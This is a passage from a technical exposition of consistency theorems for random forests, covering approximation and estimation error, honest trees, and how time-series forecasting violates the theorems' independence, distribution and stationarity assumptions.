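The number of leaves has to grow so that the trees can approximate $f$ ever more closely, but it has to grow more slowly than the number of pairs so that the average leaf contains more and more pairs. A tree with $\sqrt{a_N}$ leaves satisfies this condition. Breiman's stopping rule violates it because a fixed minimum leaf size makes the number of leaves roughly proportional to the number of pairs.

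The theorem still holds when every tree uses all the data ($a_N = N$). Scornet and colleagues add that the proof is easily adapted to show that a single tree is consistent under the same assumptions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a forest to a single tree of suitable size.

### Approximation error

The proof splits a tree's error into approximation error and estimation error. The approximation error comes from treating $f$ as constant within a leaf, and it would remain even if every leaf average were exact. The estimation error comes from using a finite sample.

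Older proofs control the approximation error by showing that the leaves shrink in every direction. That approach does not suit Breiman's trees, which may rarely cut on a useless predictor. Scornet and colleagues instead study how much $f$ varies within a leaf $A$,

$$\Delta(f,A)=\sup_{x,x'\in A}|f(x)-f(x')|,$$

and prove that this variation goes to zero in probability for the leaf that contains a new lag vector. A leaf can then span the whole range of a useless lag without harm.

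They start from an imaginary tree that uses true variances in place of sample variances. For a cell $A$, the gain from cutting predictor $j$ at $z$ is

$$L^*(j,z) = \operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A) - P(A_L \mid A)\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A_L) - P(A_R \mid A)\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A_R),$$

where conditioning on a cell means that $X$ lies in it. If an additive function varies within a cell, at least one of its components does, and some cut on that predictor has a positive gain. Repeated cuts therefore reduce the variation to zero.

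Without additivity, every available cut can have a gain of zero. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two uniform predictors lie on the same side of 0.5 and −1 when they lie on opposite sides. Wherever the first cut falls, the average outcome on both sides is 0, so the criterion cannot rank the cuts. Biau and Scornet describe a distribution for which greedy forests, which choose each cut for its immediate gain, are inconsistent.

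The next step compares the real tree with the imaginary one. For any fixed cut, the sample gain $L(j,z)$ converges to $L^*(j,z)$ by the strong law of large numbers for independent observations, which is the first use of independence. Convergence at each cut separately is not enough, because the algorithm searches over all cuts. Scornet and colleagues therefore also prove that small changes in the cuts change the sample gain only slightly. With enough data, the first $k$ cuts of the real tree then lie close to optimal cuts of the imaginary one. Because $f$ is continuous, its variation within the resulting cells is about the same in both trees, and further cuts can only reduce it.

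The argument also gives a result that is useful for long lag vectors. Suppose only $S$ of the $p$ predictors matter, none of their component functions is constant on any interval, and every predictor is available at every cut. Then, for any fixed $k$, the probability that the first $k$ cuts all fall on the $S$ relevant predictors approaches one.

The approximation argument controls leaves on average over lag vectors, not the leaf at a particular $x$, so Scornet and colleagues do not prove pointwise consistency. They warn that a forest that is consistent in mean square can be inconsistent at a fixed point, particularly near the edges of the data.

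### Estimation error and the uniform law of large numbers

Once its leaves are fixed, a tree forecasts with the step function that best fits its training data. But the same outcomes also determined the leaves, so the algorithm has in effect searched an enormous set of step functions, and the winner may fit well by chance. Scornet and colleagues exclude this possibility with a uniform law of large numbers:

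$$\sup_{g}\left|\frac{1}{a_N}\sum_{i}(g(X_i)-Y_i)^2 - \mathbb{E}\left[(g(X)-Y)^2\right]\right| \to 0 \text{ on average},$$

where the sum covers the pairs in the subsample, $g$ ranges over the step functions that the tree could produce, and the proof caps both the functions and the outcomes to keep extreme values under control.

For one fixed function $g$, the probability of a large gap between the sample average and the expectation falls exponentially with the number of independent pairs. To cover all the functions at once, the proof counts how many ways $t_N$ leaves can divide the subsample. There are at most $(p\,a_N)^{t_N}$. With 400 pairs, twelve lags and 20 leaves, this is about $10^{74}$. Apart from constants and a smaller term, the probability that the gap exceeds $\xi$ for any of the functions is then at most

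$$\exp\left(t_N\log(p\,a_N) - c\,\xi^2\,\frac{a_N}{\beta_N^4}\right),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the cap on the functions and $c$ is a constant. The second term has to outgrow the first. This is the most demanding use of independence in the proof, because a weaker inequality, with a probability that fell only like $1/a_N$, could not offset so many partitions.

The ninth power of the logarithm also comes from this bound. Normal noise has no upper limit, so the cap has to grow, and Scornet and colleagues let it grow like $(\log a_N)^2$. The fourth power of the cap contributes eight factors of the logarithm, and the count of partitions contributes one. With bounded noise, a single factor is enough. The condition is useless as a practical guide to tree size, since $(\log a)^9$ is larger than $a$ for every subsample from 4 pairs to about 25 trillion.

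Removing the cap at the end requires only that extreme errors are rare, so this step does not need independent data. Because squaring is convex, the forest's mean squared error is at most that of a single tree, which completes the proof.

### Fully grown trees

Scornet and colleagues prove a separate theorem for trees with exactly one pair in each leaf, so that $t_N=a_N$. Each forecast from such a tree contains the full noise of one outcome, so the tree is never consistent by itself and any consistency has to come from averaging trees.

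In the notation for forest weights used earlier, the noise in the forecast is $\sum_i\alpha_i(X)U_i$, and its expected square is

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\alpha_i(X)^2U_i^2] + \sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}[\alpha_i(X)\alpha_j(X)U_iU_j].$$

The first sum is at most the largest weight times the largest squared error. A pair receives weight only from trees whose subsample includes it, so no weight exceeds $a_N/N$. The largest of $N$ squared normal errors is of order $\log N$. The theorem therefore requires $a_N\log N/N \to 0$, so the share of the data that each tree uses must shrink to zero as $N$ grows.

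The second sum is harder, because the cuts depend on the outcomes and the weights therefore depend on the errors. To control it, Scornet and colleagues add a condition that they call H2, which has two alternative versions. For one of them, let $\psi_{ij}$ be the probability that pair $i$ shares a leaf with $X$ in one tree and pair $j$ does so in another, given all the lag vectors and the random choices made in growing the trees. Let $\psi_{ij}(Y_i,Y_j)$ be the same probability when the outcomes of the two pairs are also given. The requirement is that

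$$(\log a_N)^{2p-2}(\log N)^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\neq j}|\psi_{ij}(Y_i,Y_j)-\psi_{ij}|^2\right] \to 0.$$

Two outcomes out of $N$ should thus have almost no influence on whether their pairs share a leaf with $X$. The other version limits the correlation between a pair's error and the event of sharing a leaf. Either way, the cross terms vanish in the limit only because the errors of different pairs are independent given all the lag vectors. (In an autoregression, later lag vectors contain earlier outcomes, so this step fails at once.)

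H2, the theorem's main condition, holds when the cuts do not depend on the outcomes or when there is no noise. Scornet and colleagues do not know whether it holds for Breiman's cuts in general. In *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) described their work as the first consistency result for data-driven cuts that does not require ever-larger leaves. He also concluded that the theory as a whole gave converging reasons for the success of forests, which was generous given that H2 had not been verified for Breiman's cuts in general.

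### Subsampling instead of the bootstrap

Both theorems assume that each tree is grown on a subsample drawn without replacement instead of a bootstrap sample. Scornet and colleagues call this change harmless and say it avoids mathematical difficulties. But their theorem for fully grown trees also requires the subsamples to be small relative to the data, and subsample size can determine whether a forest is consistent.

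A forest of fully grown trees can be inconsistent even with one predictor. Each threshold lies halfway between neighbouring data points, so a tree forecasts the outcome of the pair nearest to $x$ in its bootstrap sample. An ordinary bootstrap sample includes the nearest pair in the full data with probability 0.63, so that pair has a weight of 0.63 in the forest. The second nearest has a weight of 0.23 and the third 0.09. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the forecast has variance $0.46\sigma^2$, the sum of the squared weights times $\sigma^2$. This variance does not shrink as the sample grows, so the forecast does not converge to the true regression function.

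If each tree instead uses a fraction $r$ of the pairs, drawn without replacement, the variance is about $r\sigma^2/(2-r)$, which goes to zero as $r$ does. Circular blocks do not help, because they leave the nearest pair's weight at 0.63, which keeps the variance above $0.39\sigma^2$. The example is extreme, because leaves of five pairs and random cuts on several predictors spread the weight more widely, but it shows that results for small subsamples do not automatically extend to the bootstrap.

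### Honest trees and a normal limit

Wager and Athey (2018), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, avoid H2 by changing the trees. They mainly wanted to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people, but they also prove a theorem for ordinary regression. The theorem concerns honest trees, which use each pair's outcome either to choose cuts or to compute leaf averages, but not both. One way to grow such a tree is to divide its subsample into two halves and use one for each task.

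In the eight-value example, an honest tree could choose its cut from the pairs for $t$ = 3, 5 and 7. The best cut is on $Y_t$ at 1.5. The pairs for $t$ = 2, 4 and 6 then give leaf averages of −2 below the cut and 1.5 above it, so the forecast for time 9 is −2. If the pairs were independent, the outcomes averaged in the leaves would be independent of the cut. Here the two sets of pairs are not fully separate, because the outcome for $t=3$ is also a lag in the pair for $t=4$.

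Wager and Athey assume i.i.d. pairs with uniform predictors. The regression function and the conditional mean of the squared outcome must both be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that each changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two points. The regression function need not be additive. The noise must have positive variance and a finite moment of some order above two.

The trees have to meet several conditions besides honesty. Every cut leaves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of a cell's pairs on each side, with $\alpha$ no greater than 0.2, and the final leaves contain between $k$ and $2k-1$ pairs for a fixed $k$. At every cut, each of the $p$ predictors has a probability of at least $\pi/p$ of being the one used, for some constant $\pi$ between 0 and 1. The order of the pairs must not affect the forecast. Finally, the subsample size $s_N$ grows like $N^\beta$ with

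$$1-\left(1+\frac{p}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log(1/(1-\alpha))}\right)^{-1} < \beta < 1.$$

Under these conditions, the forest's error at a fixed $x$, divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_N(x)$, approaches a standard normal distribution. Since $\sigma_N(x)$ also goes to zero, the forest is pointwise consistent.

Balanced cuts spread over all predictors make the leaf around $x$ shrink on every side. The lower limit on $\beta$ ensures that it shrinks fast enough for the bias to be negligible relative to $\sigma_N(x)$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\pi=1$, this limit is 0.94 for two predictors and 0.99 for twelve. Applied literally to 10,000 pairs, these exponents require subsamples of more than 5,500 and 9,000 pairs, respectively. For independent data, the correlation between two trees, in the sense used earlier, is at most $s_N/N$. When this fraction is so close to 1, the bound guarantees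 almost no benefit from averaging at realistic sample sizes.

Independence enters the proof in three places. It makes the outcomes in the leaf-averaging half fresh draws, given the cuts. It also allows Wager and Athey to approximate the forest by a sum with one separate term for each pair $W_i$,

$$\hat f_N(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f_N(x)] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat f_N(x)\mid W_i]-\mathbb{E}[\hat f_N(x)]\right),$$

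and a central limit theorem for independent terms then makes the sum approximately normal.

The third place is the variance estimate, known as the infinitesimal jackknife:

$$\hat\sigma_N^2(x)=\frac{N-1}{N}\left(\frac{N}{N-s_N}\right)^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Cov}_b\left(T_b(x),w_{b,i}\right)^2.$$

Here $w_{b,i}$ is 1 if tree $b$ uses pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is taken over the trees of one forest. A pair contributes a lot if trees that include it give noticeably different forecasts from trees that do not. Wager and Athey prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true variance converges to one. The formula sums the pairs' separate contributions, with no terms for covariances between pairs. For a tree with no cuts it reduces to the sample variance divided by $N$, so it understates the error of the mean of a positively autocorrelated series as badly as the ordinary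 bootstrap does.

### Simplified forests and high dimensions

Other theorems establish convergence rates, often by simplifying the forest. Biau (2010), in *Analysis of a Random Forests Model*, studied trees grown without a bootstrap. Each split chooses predictor $j$ with probability $p_j$ and cuts the cell at its midpoint. If only $S$ predictors matter, Biau's rate depends on $S$ and not on the number of irrelevant predictors. Arlot and Genuer (2014), in *Analysis of purely random forests bias*, point out that this requires probabilities close to $1/S$ for each relevant predictor and close to zero for the others. One can obtain such probabilities using a second, independent sample.

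For a Lipschitz function, Biau's bound on the mean squared error shrinks at the rate $N^{-0.75/(S\log 2+0.75)}$. With five relevant lags ($S=5$), the exponent is about 0.18 in size, so halving the bound takes about 49 times as much data. Halving the error at the best possible rate for a general Lipschitz function of twelve predictors would take 128 times as much. Klusowski (2021) later improved Biau's rate in *Sharp Analysis of a Simple Model for Random Forests* by analyzing bias and variance more precisely.

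Wager and Walther (2015), in *Adaptive Concentration of Regression Trees, with Application to Random Forests*, let the trees use the same outcomes to choose cuts and to compute leaf averages. They bound the largest difference between a leaf's sample average and its true average outcome, across all leaves a tree could form. With $d$ predictors and at least $k$ pairs in every leaf, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(N)\log(d)/k}$. For a single leaf chosen in advance, the typical difference is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 10,000 pairs and 100 predictors, the search over leaves multiplies this by about 6.5. The argument is related to Scornet and colleagues' uniform law and uses independence in the same way, to make large deviations rare enough that the bound holds for every possible leaf at once.

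Wager and Walther use this bound to prove that forests that don't use separate data to choose the cuts are consistent when only a few of many predictors matter. The bound goes to zero only if $k$ grows, so their leaves have to grow with the sample. Zhang and colleagues contrast this requirement with classic random forest implementations, which fix the minimum leaf size.

Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests*, replace additivity with a condition they call sufficient impurity decrease. In every cell $A$, the best cut must remove at least a fixed share $c$ of the variance of the regression function:

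$$\max_{j,z}L^*(j,z)\ge c\,\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid A).$$

A linear function of $p$ independent uniform predictors satisfies the condition that, in every cell, some cut removes at least a fraction $c$ of the variance. The predictor that contributes most accounts for at least $1/p$ of the variance in a cell, and a cut at its midpoint removes three quarters of that contribution, so $c$ can be $3/(4p)$. The example in which the outcome depends on whether two predictors lie on the same side of 0.5 violates the condition, because the variance is 1 and no single cut reduces it. Under this condition, Chi and colleagues show that the error shrinks like a power of the sample size, even with many predictors.

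According to the overview in *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023), Klusowski and Tian proved consistency for additive functions when the number of predictors grows almost exponentially with the sample size, and for functions with interactions if the cuts achieve a sufficient gain in the data.

### How the theory stands now

*Theory of random forests*, a 2025 survey by Erwan Scornet and Giles Hooker, compares the convergence rates of different variants to identify the effect of each part of the algorithm, and treats normal limits as a separate line of research. Scornet's lecture *Explainability via tree-based methods*, from the same year, still divides the literature into simplified forests, built independently of the data, and "more data-dependent" ones. None of the theorems above covers Breiman's forest with its usual settings,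 which combine bootstrap samples as large as the data, cuts chosen and leaf averages computed from the same outcomes, and leaves of fixed minimum size.

Recent consistency theory includes the bootstrap, though for honest trees. In *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, Bladt and Lemvig (2026) argue that the complexity of data-driven cuts has occasionally led to gaps in earlier proofs, and offer an elementary alternative modelled on kernel smoothing. They assume that the predictors have a continuous density on $[0,1]^p$ bounded away from zero and infinity. An honest tree is then pointwise consistent if the sides of the leaf around $x$ shrink to zero while the leaf's volume times the number of predictor-response pairs used for leaf averages goes to infinity.

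Given the cuts, suppose each of $n$ leaf-averaging pairs falls in the leaf with probability $q$. The expected square of the number that do is

$$nq + n(n-1)q^2,$$

where the factor $q^2$ is the probability that two different pairs both fall in the leaf. This product is correct only for independent pairs. With dependent pairs, a sum of covariances would be added, as in the variance of a mean.

Bladt and Lemvig also show how much stronger uniform consistency is than pointwise consistency. In trees with midpoint cuts on randomly chosen predictors, the leaf around any fixed $x$ eventually shrinks on every side. But if each cut uses predictor $j$ with probability $p_j$ below one half, the probability that at least one leaf has no cut on that predictor approaches $(1-2p_j)/(1-p_j)$ as the tree grows deeper. With twelve equally likely lags, this is 0.91. Forcing a cut on every predictor at regular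 intervals prevents this problem.

Drawing with replacement before dividing the data could put copies of the same pair in both halves and destroy honesty. Bladt and Lemvig therefore divide first and resample each half separately. Each tree, as well as the forest, is then weakly consistent even with the ordinary full-size bootstrap, provided the leaves still shrink and fill as required. A minimum leaf size that grows faster than the square root of the number of pairs is enough to fill them. *Random Jump Forests* (2026) contains a similar theorem for processes that jump between states, with a fixed number of trees and resampling with or without replacement.

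Even this more general treatment of resampling excludes blocks. Bladt and Lemvig require the weights of the pairs to be exchangeable, so the joint distribution of two pairs' weights must be the same whichever two pairs are chosen. Block sampling violates this requirement because it draws neighbouring pairs together, so the theorem does not cover a forest grown on blocks, even when the data are independent.

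## Which assumptions a forecasting problem breaks

The theorems for independent data also restrict the distributions of the predictors and errors, and they assume that accuracy is measured at a point independent of the training data. A time series violates nearly all of these conditions. When a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but the forest may still converge to the regression function, so each condition must be checked separately.

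### Overlapping pairs

With $p$ lags and a horizon of 1, a value in the middle of a series belongs to $p+1$ pairs, as the outcome in one and a lag in the next $p$. With twelve lags, consecutive lag vectors share eleven entries.

Because of this overlap, any proof that holds the predictors fixed and treats only the errors as random, like Scornet and colleagues' proof for fully grown trees, does not apply. In the eight-value series, the lag vectors for $t$ = 3 to 7 contain the outcomes of the pairs for $t$ = 2 to 6. The six lag vectors and the regression function therefore determine five of the six errors.

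The conclusion is sturdier than the proof. Take a fixed cell $A$ and let $I_t$ be 1 if the lag vector $X_t$ lies in it and 0 otherwise. In a nonlinear autoregression, the total noise in the cell is the sum of the terms $I_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$. For two dates $s<t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[I_s\varepsilon_{s+1}\,I_t\varepsilon_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}\big[I_s\varepsilon_{s+1}I_t\;\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{t+1}\mid Y_t, Y_{t-1},\dots]\big] = 0,$$

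because everything except the newest error is known at time $t$, and that error has mean zero given the past. The noise therefore has the same variance as with independent pairs. Davis and Nielsen use this property in their proof. It requires only that past values do not predict the error, whereas a proof that fixes all the predictors also needs future lag vectors to contain no information about it.

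Convergence requires dependence to fade as observations get further apart in time. Suppose a coin toss sets a level $M$ to 1 or −1 for the whole series, and each value is $M$ plus an independent standard normal error. Every pair of consecutive values has the same distribution. With one lag, the regression function is $f(x)=\tanh(x)$, the average of the two possible levels weighted by their probabilities given one observed value. But a single series contains only one level, so a forest whose leaves hold more and more observations as the series grows converges to $M$ at every $x$. At $x=0$, the regression function is 0 and the forest approaches 1 or −1. The consistency claim is therefore false, although the forest's forecast is better than $f(x)$ because it estimates the level from the whole series. Mixing conditions exclude such series.

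### The distribution of the lags

Scornet and colleagues assume that the predictors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Uniformity alone is not restrictive. Zhang and colleagues point out that an increasing transformation of a predictor does not change the choice of cuts, so we can replace each lag by its rank, the probability that the series takes a lower value. These ranks are uniform, but those of neighbouring lags are still dependent. Their joint density, called the copula density, equals 1 everywhere if the lags are independent. A common assumption, weaker than independence, is that it stays between two positive constants.

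For two normal lags with correlation $\rho$ and ranks $u$ and $v$, the copula density is

$$c(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\left(\frac{2\rho ab-\rho^2(a^2+b^2)}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the standard normal values with ranks $u$ and $v$. If the lags have equal ranks, then $b=a$ and the exponent becomes $\rho a^2/(1+\rho)$. If they have opposite ranks, then $b=-a$ and it becomes $-\rho a^2/(1-\rho)$. With a positive correlation, the density therefore grows without limit towards one corner of the square and falls to zero towards another. The table shows this for the autoregression with coefficient 0.8.

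| Rank of the latest value | Density if the previous value has the same rank | Density if it has the opposite rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 18 | $7\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.999 | 116 | $4\times10^{-17}$ |

Any correlation other than zero eventually has the same effect. Davis and Nielsen remark that, for a Gaussian series with two or more lags, the copula condition holds only if $f=0$ almost everywhere, in which case past values don't help predict the next one.

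The remark is slightly too strong. The series $Y_{t+1}=0.8\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+1}$ interleaves two independent autoregressions, so neighbouring values are independent. The copula density of two lags is therefore 1, yet $f$ is 0.8 times the older lag. In general, the condition requires the correlations at gaps 1 to $p-1$ to be zero, so only the oldest lag can have any influence. The condition fails in this example if the forecaster adds a third lag, and it still excludes almost every Gaussian series that anyone would forecast from several lags.

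Proofs use the density bounds to relate the volume of a leaf to the number of pairs in it. Without these bounds, a large region can be nearly empty. If the two lags were independent, one pair in 100 would combine a latest value in the top tenth with a previous value in the bottom tenth. In the autoregression, about one pair in 660,000 does. A forest grown on 400 pairs would have to use distant data to forecast in that region, but such forecasts are equally rare, so they add little to the mean squared error. Mean-square consistency therefore remains plausible even though the proof fails.

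The rank transformation also hides the assumption that the regression function is bounded. As a function of the rank $u$, the autoregression's $f(x)=0.8x$ goes to infinity as $u$ approaches 1, so it fails Scornet and colleagues' requirement of continuity on the closed interval from 0 to 1. Davis and Nielsen note that essentially all theoretical work on forests implicitly assumes a bounded regression function. One of their simulations uses a function that equals $0.5x$ between −10 and 10 and is constant beyond. Flattening $0.8x$ at the same points would affect about one step in 500 million, too few for a forecaster to notice.

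Unbounded lagged values matter more for uniform consistency. A forest's forecast is constant beyond its outermost cuts. If the true regression function is $f(x)=\sin x$, where $x$ is the lagged value, the largest error over all $x$ is at least 1 however much data the forest has. The forest can converge uniformly only over a bounded range.

A bounded regression function does not guarantee the density bounds either. To derive them, Davis and Nielsen also assume that the ratio $F(x+\tau)/F(x)$, where $F$ is the errors' distribution function, is bounded in $x$ for every positive $\tau$. They state incorrectly that normal errors satisfy this condition. For standard normal errors and $\tau=1$, the ratio grows without limit as $x$ decreases, from 17 at $x=-3$ to 290 at $x=-6$ and about 15,000 at $x=-10$. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and which they use in their simulations,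 it never exceeds 2.72. Their theorem as stated therefore excludes autoregressions with normal errors, the most familiar kind, even after the regression function is flattened.

### Errors beyond one step

Direct forecasts more than one step ahead have correlated errors even if the shocks that drive the series are independent. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, substituting the equation for $Y_{t+1}$ into the one for $Y_{t+2}$ gives

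$$Y_{t+2}=0.64\,Y_t+\underbrace{0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}}_{U_{t+2}}.$$

The error in the next pair is $U_{t+3}=0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+2}+\varepsilon_{t+3}$, which shares the shock $\varepsilon_{t+2}$ with the error before it. If the shocks have variance 1, each error has variance $0.64+1=1.64$ and the two errors have covariance 0.8, so their correlation is $0.8/1.64$, or about 0.49. Errors two or more steps apart share no shock and are independent.

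For a horizon of $h$ and a coefficient of $\phi$, the correlation between errors $s$ steps apart is

$$\phi^s\,\frac{1-\phi^{2(h-s)}}{1-\phi^{2h}}\qquad (s<h),$$

and zero at longer gaps.

| Horizon | Error variance | Correlation of neighbouring errors | Shortest gap with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.71 | 4 |
| 12 | 2.76 | 0.80 | 12 |

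The cross terms in the variance of a cell's total noise are no longer zero. At horizon 2, two neighbouring pairs contribute 0.8 times the probability that both fall in the cell. Two pairs contribute only if they are fewer than $h$ steps apart, so the variance is at most $2h-1$ times what it would be without the correlation. That factor is 3 at horizon 2 and 23 at horizon 12. Much more data may be needed, but the noise in a cell's average still shrinks to zero as the cell fills, because the factor is constant.

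Existing theorems for time series do not cover dependent errors. Goehry allows the pairs to be dependent but assumes that the errors are independent. Goehry acknowledges that this assumption may not hold for mixing data and suggests removing it in future work. Davis and Nielsen, and Zhang and colleagues, also assume independent errors.

In the linear example with one lag, a forecaster could restore independence by training on every second pair, but would lose half the data. Those pairs follow an autoregression with coefficient 0.64 and independent errors. In a nonlinear series, the spread of the error also depends on the lag vector. With the flattened version of $0.8x$, the two-step error has variance 1.64 where the intermediate value falls on the sloping part and 1 where it falls on the flat part. This dependence violates the assumption that the noise is independent of the predictors, even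 among pairs far apart in time.

### Honest splitting

For honest trees, the pairs used to choose the cuts must contain no information about the errors in the pairs averaged in the leaves. *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series* (Lunde, 2019) explains that this fails for a dependent series because the distribution of an estimate from the second half, given the first half, generally differs from its unconditional distribution.

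The difference can be small. Suppose the first 200 of 400 values from the autoregression end at 3. The expected average of the next 200 values is then

$$\frac{3\,(0.8+0.8^2+\cdots+0.8^{200})}{200}\approx 0.06$$

instead of 0. The standard deviation of that average is about 0.35. With longer halves of length $n$, the shift shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard deviation only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the effect eventually disappears.

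Lunde proves a general version of this result. If the series is beta-mixing and the estimate is well behaved, the conditional distribution approaches the one that an independent second half would produce. Lunde applies the result to regression coefficients after model selection, not to forests, and uses one continuous stretch of data to select the model and another to estimate the coefficients.

The honest trees in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* split each subsample at random, so the two halves are interleaved in time. The algorithm may also use the predictors from the averaging half to place the cuts, but not the outcomes. Excluding the outcomes achieves little with lagged data, because later lag vectors contain them.

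Shiraishi, Nakamura and Shibuki (2022), in *Time series quantile regression using random forests*, adapt these trees to estimate quantiles of a nonlinear autoregression. In one step of their proof, they treat an averaging pair as unaffected by the cuts if no splitting pair lies within $p+1$ steps of it. They justify this by calling the series $p$-dependent, which would mean that values more than $p$ steps apart are independent. An autoregression does not have this property, so the step is invalid. With a coefficient of 0.8 and $p=1$, for example, values ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.11. A better argument might still prove the theorem, because the dependence fades exponentially under their assumptions.

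Close neighbours are also common at realistic sample sizes. With two lags and 10,000 pairs, the theorem's lower limit on subsample size is about 5,500. At that size, about 85% of the averaging pairs would have a splitting pair within three steps. Using two continuous stretches with a gap between them would leave far less dependence between the halves, but the cuts would then reflect one period and the leaf averages another. Lunde acknowledges that a model chosen on the first half may suit the second half poorly if the series has changed.

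### Stationarity

When a series is not stationary, the forest can fail to be consistent. Suppose the autoregression's coefficient switches from 0.8 to −0.8 halfway through the data. The series has the same bell-shaped distribution in both halves, so a narrow leaf around $x=2$ contains about as many pairs from before the switch as from after it. The average outcome is 1.6 in the old pairs and −1.6 in the new ones. The forest therefore forecasts about 0, although the correct forecast is now −1.6. A longer series does not reduce this error if the switch still comes halfway through.

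If the switch happened at a fixed date and the new regime lasts, the old pairs gradually lose influence. Once they make up a tenth of the data, the forecast at $x=2$ is about −1.28. The forest is consistent in this thought experiment, but its error falls only as fast as the old pairs' share of the data. Resampling in blocks would not help, because the samples would still include blocks from both regimes.

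A random walk, $Y_{t+1}=Y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$, breaks the assumption that all lag vectors have the same distribution, even though the relation between one value and the next, $f(x)=x$, never changes. Mean-square consistency averages the error over a new lag vector with the same distribution as the old ones, so it has no meaning for a series with no long-run distribution. Data also accumulate slowly near any given level. In 10,000 steps with standard normal errors, a random walk is expected to come within 0.5 of its starting value about 80 times, while the autoregression with coefficient 0.8 is expected to come within 0.5 of zero about 2,400 times. Four times as many steps only double the number for the random walk. A steady trend is worse, because the series never returns to an old level and the forest cannot extrapolate to new ones.

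Long memory is a milder problem. The covariance stationarity that Masini and colleagues assume excludes some long-memory series but not all. If the autocorrelations fall like $s^{-0.4}$ at gap $s$, the variance of an average of $N$ values shrinks like $N^{-0.4}$, so halving the standard error takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for independent data. A tree with no cuts predicts such an average, so this is its whole error. The average still converges, but theorems that assume exponential mixing and the rates they give do not apply. A fixed number of lags cannot capture all of a long memory, so even one-step errors remain correlated.

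Lunde argues that real series rarely meet stationarity assumptions, and avoids those assumptions by letting the target change with the sample. The resulting confidence intervals are for coefficients that describe the observed period. Lunde calls this kind of statement "retrospective", and it guarantees nothing about future values. Forecasting requires some link between past and future, and assuming stationarity is the simplest way to supply one.

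### The latest lag vector

A forecast starts from the latest lag vector, $X_T$, which shares values with the newest training pairs. Masini and colleagues define two kinds of prediction consistency for the error $\Delta_h(X_T)=|\hat f_h(X_T)-f_h(X_T)|$. Both require large errors to become improbable, but unconditional consistency treats $X_T$ as random, like the rest of the series, while conditional consistency takes the probability given $X_T=x$ for a particular $x$. Conditional consistency for almost every $x$ implies unconditional consistency. The conditional version is closer to what a forecaster wants, because the present situation is known and may be unusual.

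Most theorems for forests evaluate the forest at a fixed $x$, without conditioning on the end of the series, or at an independent draw. Davis and Nielsen's theorem has a part for each. Neither kind of result guarantees that the estimate is accurate at the latest lag vector, where the forecast is made. Suppose an estimate equals $f$ everywhere except within $1/T$ of that vector, where it is wrong by 1. The probability of an error at a fixed $x$ or at an independent draw goes to zero as $T$ grows, but the actual forecast is wrong by 1 every time.

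A forest has a weaker form of this defect. In the autoregression with one lag, suppose the last two values are both 3. The newest training pair then has a lag of 3 and an outcome of 3, while $f(3)=2.4$, so its error is 0.6. If the lag vector of 3 were independent of the training data, the errors in its leaf would have mean zero. Here the newest pair's error of 0.6 raises the forecast by 0.12 in a leaf of five pairs. The effect shrinks as leaves hold more pairs, because only a few recent pairs are tied to the latest lag vector in this way.

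Uniform consistency over bounded ranges closes the gap between the theorem and the forecast. With one lag, for any tolerance $\delta$ and any bound $K$,

$$P\big(\Delta_h(X_T)>\delta\big)\le P\Big(\sup_{|x|\le K}|\hat f_h(x)-f_h(x)|>\delta\Big)+P(|X_T|>K).$$

Uniform consistency makes the first probability on the right go to zero, whatever the dependence between $X_T$ and the forest. Stationarity keeps the second small at every date, and in the autoregression with normal errors it is 0.3% for $K=5$. The forest is therefore unconditionally consistent at the actual forecast point, but this does not provide a guarantee for a particular rare situation.

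### Unproved and false

The conditions in a consistency theorem are sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary. Showing that a forest fails without one of them requires a counterexample, such as the series whose level is set by a coin toss or the one whose coefficient switches sign halfway through. Overlapping pairs, correlated lags and shared shocks don't provide such a counterexample, because the average in a fixed cell still converges.

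However, a real tree's cells depend on the outcomes, so a proof has to account for every cell the tree might form.

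## What has been proved for dependent series

Proofs for independent data use exponential inequalities to cover every cell a tree might form, and these inequalities assume that the pairs are drawn independently. To extend these proofs to time series, researchers either replace stretches of the series with independent copies or use inequalities designed for dependent data.

### Independent copies of blocks

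We can divide $N$ pairs into consecutive blocks of $m$ pairs and keep every second block. With 400 pairs and $m=20$, this keeps pairs 1 to 20, 41 to 60 and so on up to 361 to 380. Twenty pairs separate neighbouring kept blocks, so if dependence fades as the time between pairs grows, the kept blocks are almost independent.

A lemma that Bin Yu published in 1994, which Goehry uses throughout, puts a number on "almost". Let $u$ be any quantity that depends only on the $\mu$ kept blocks and lies between 0 and $K$. Let $\tilde{\mathbb E}[u]$ be the expectation it would have if the blocks were independent of each other but unchanged inside. Then

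$$\left|\,\mathbb E[u]-\tilde{\mathbb E}[u]\,\right| \le K\mu\,\beta_m ,$$

where $\beta_m$ is the beta-mixing coefficient at gap $m$. To see why, replace the blocks one at a time. The mixing coefficient bounds how much the earlier blocks can alter the probability of any event in the next one, so each replacement changes the expectation by at most $K\beta_m$, and there are at most $\mu$ replacements.

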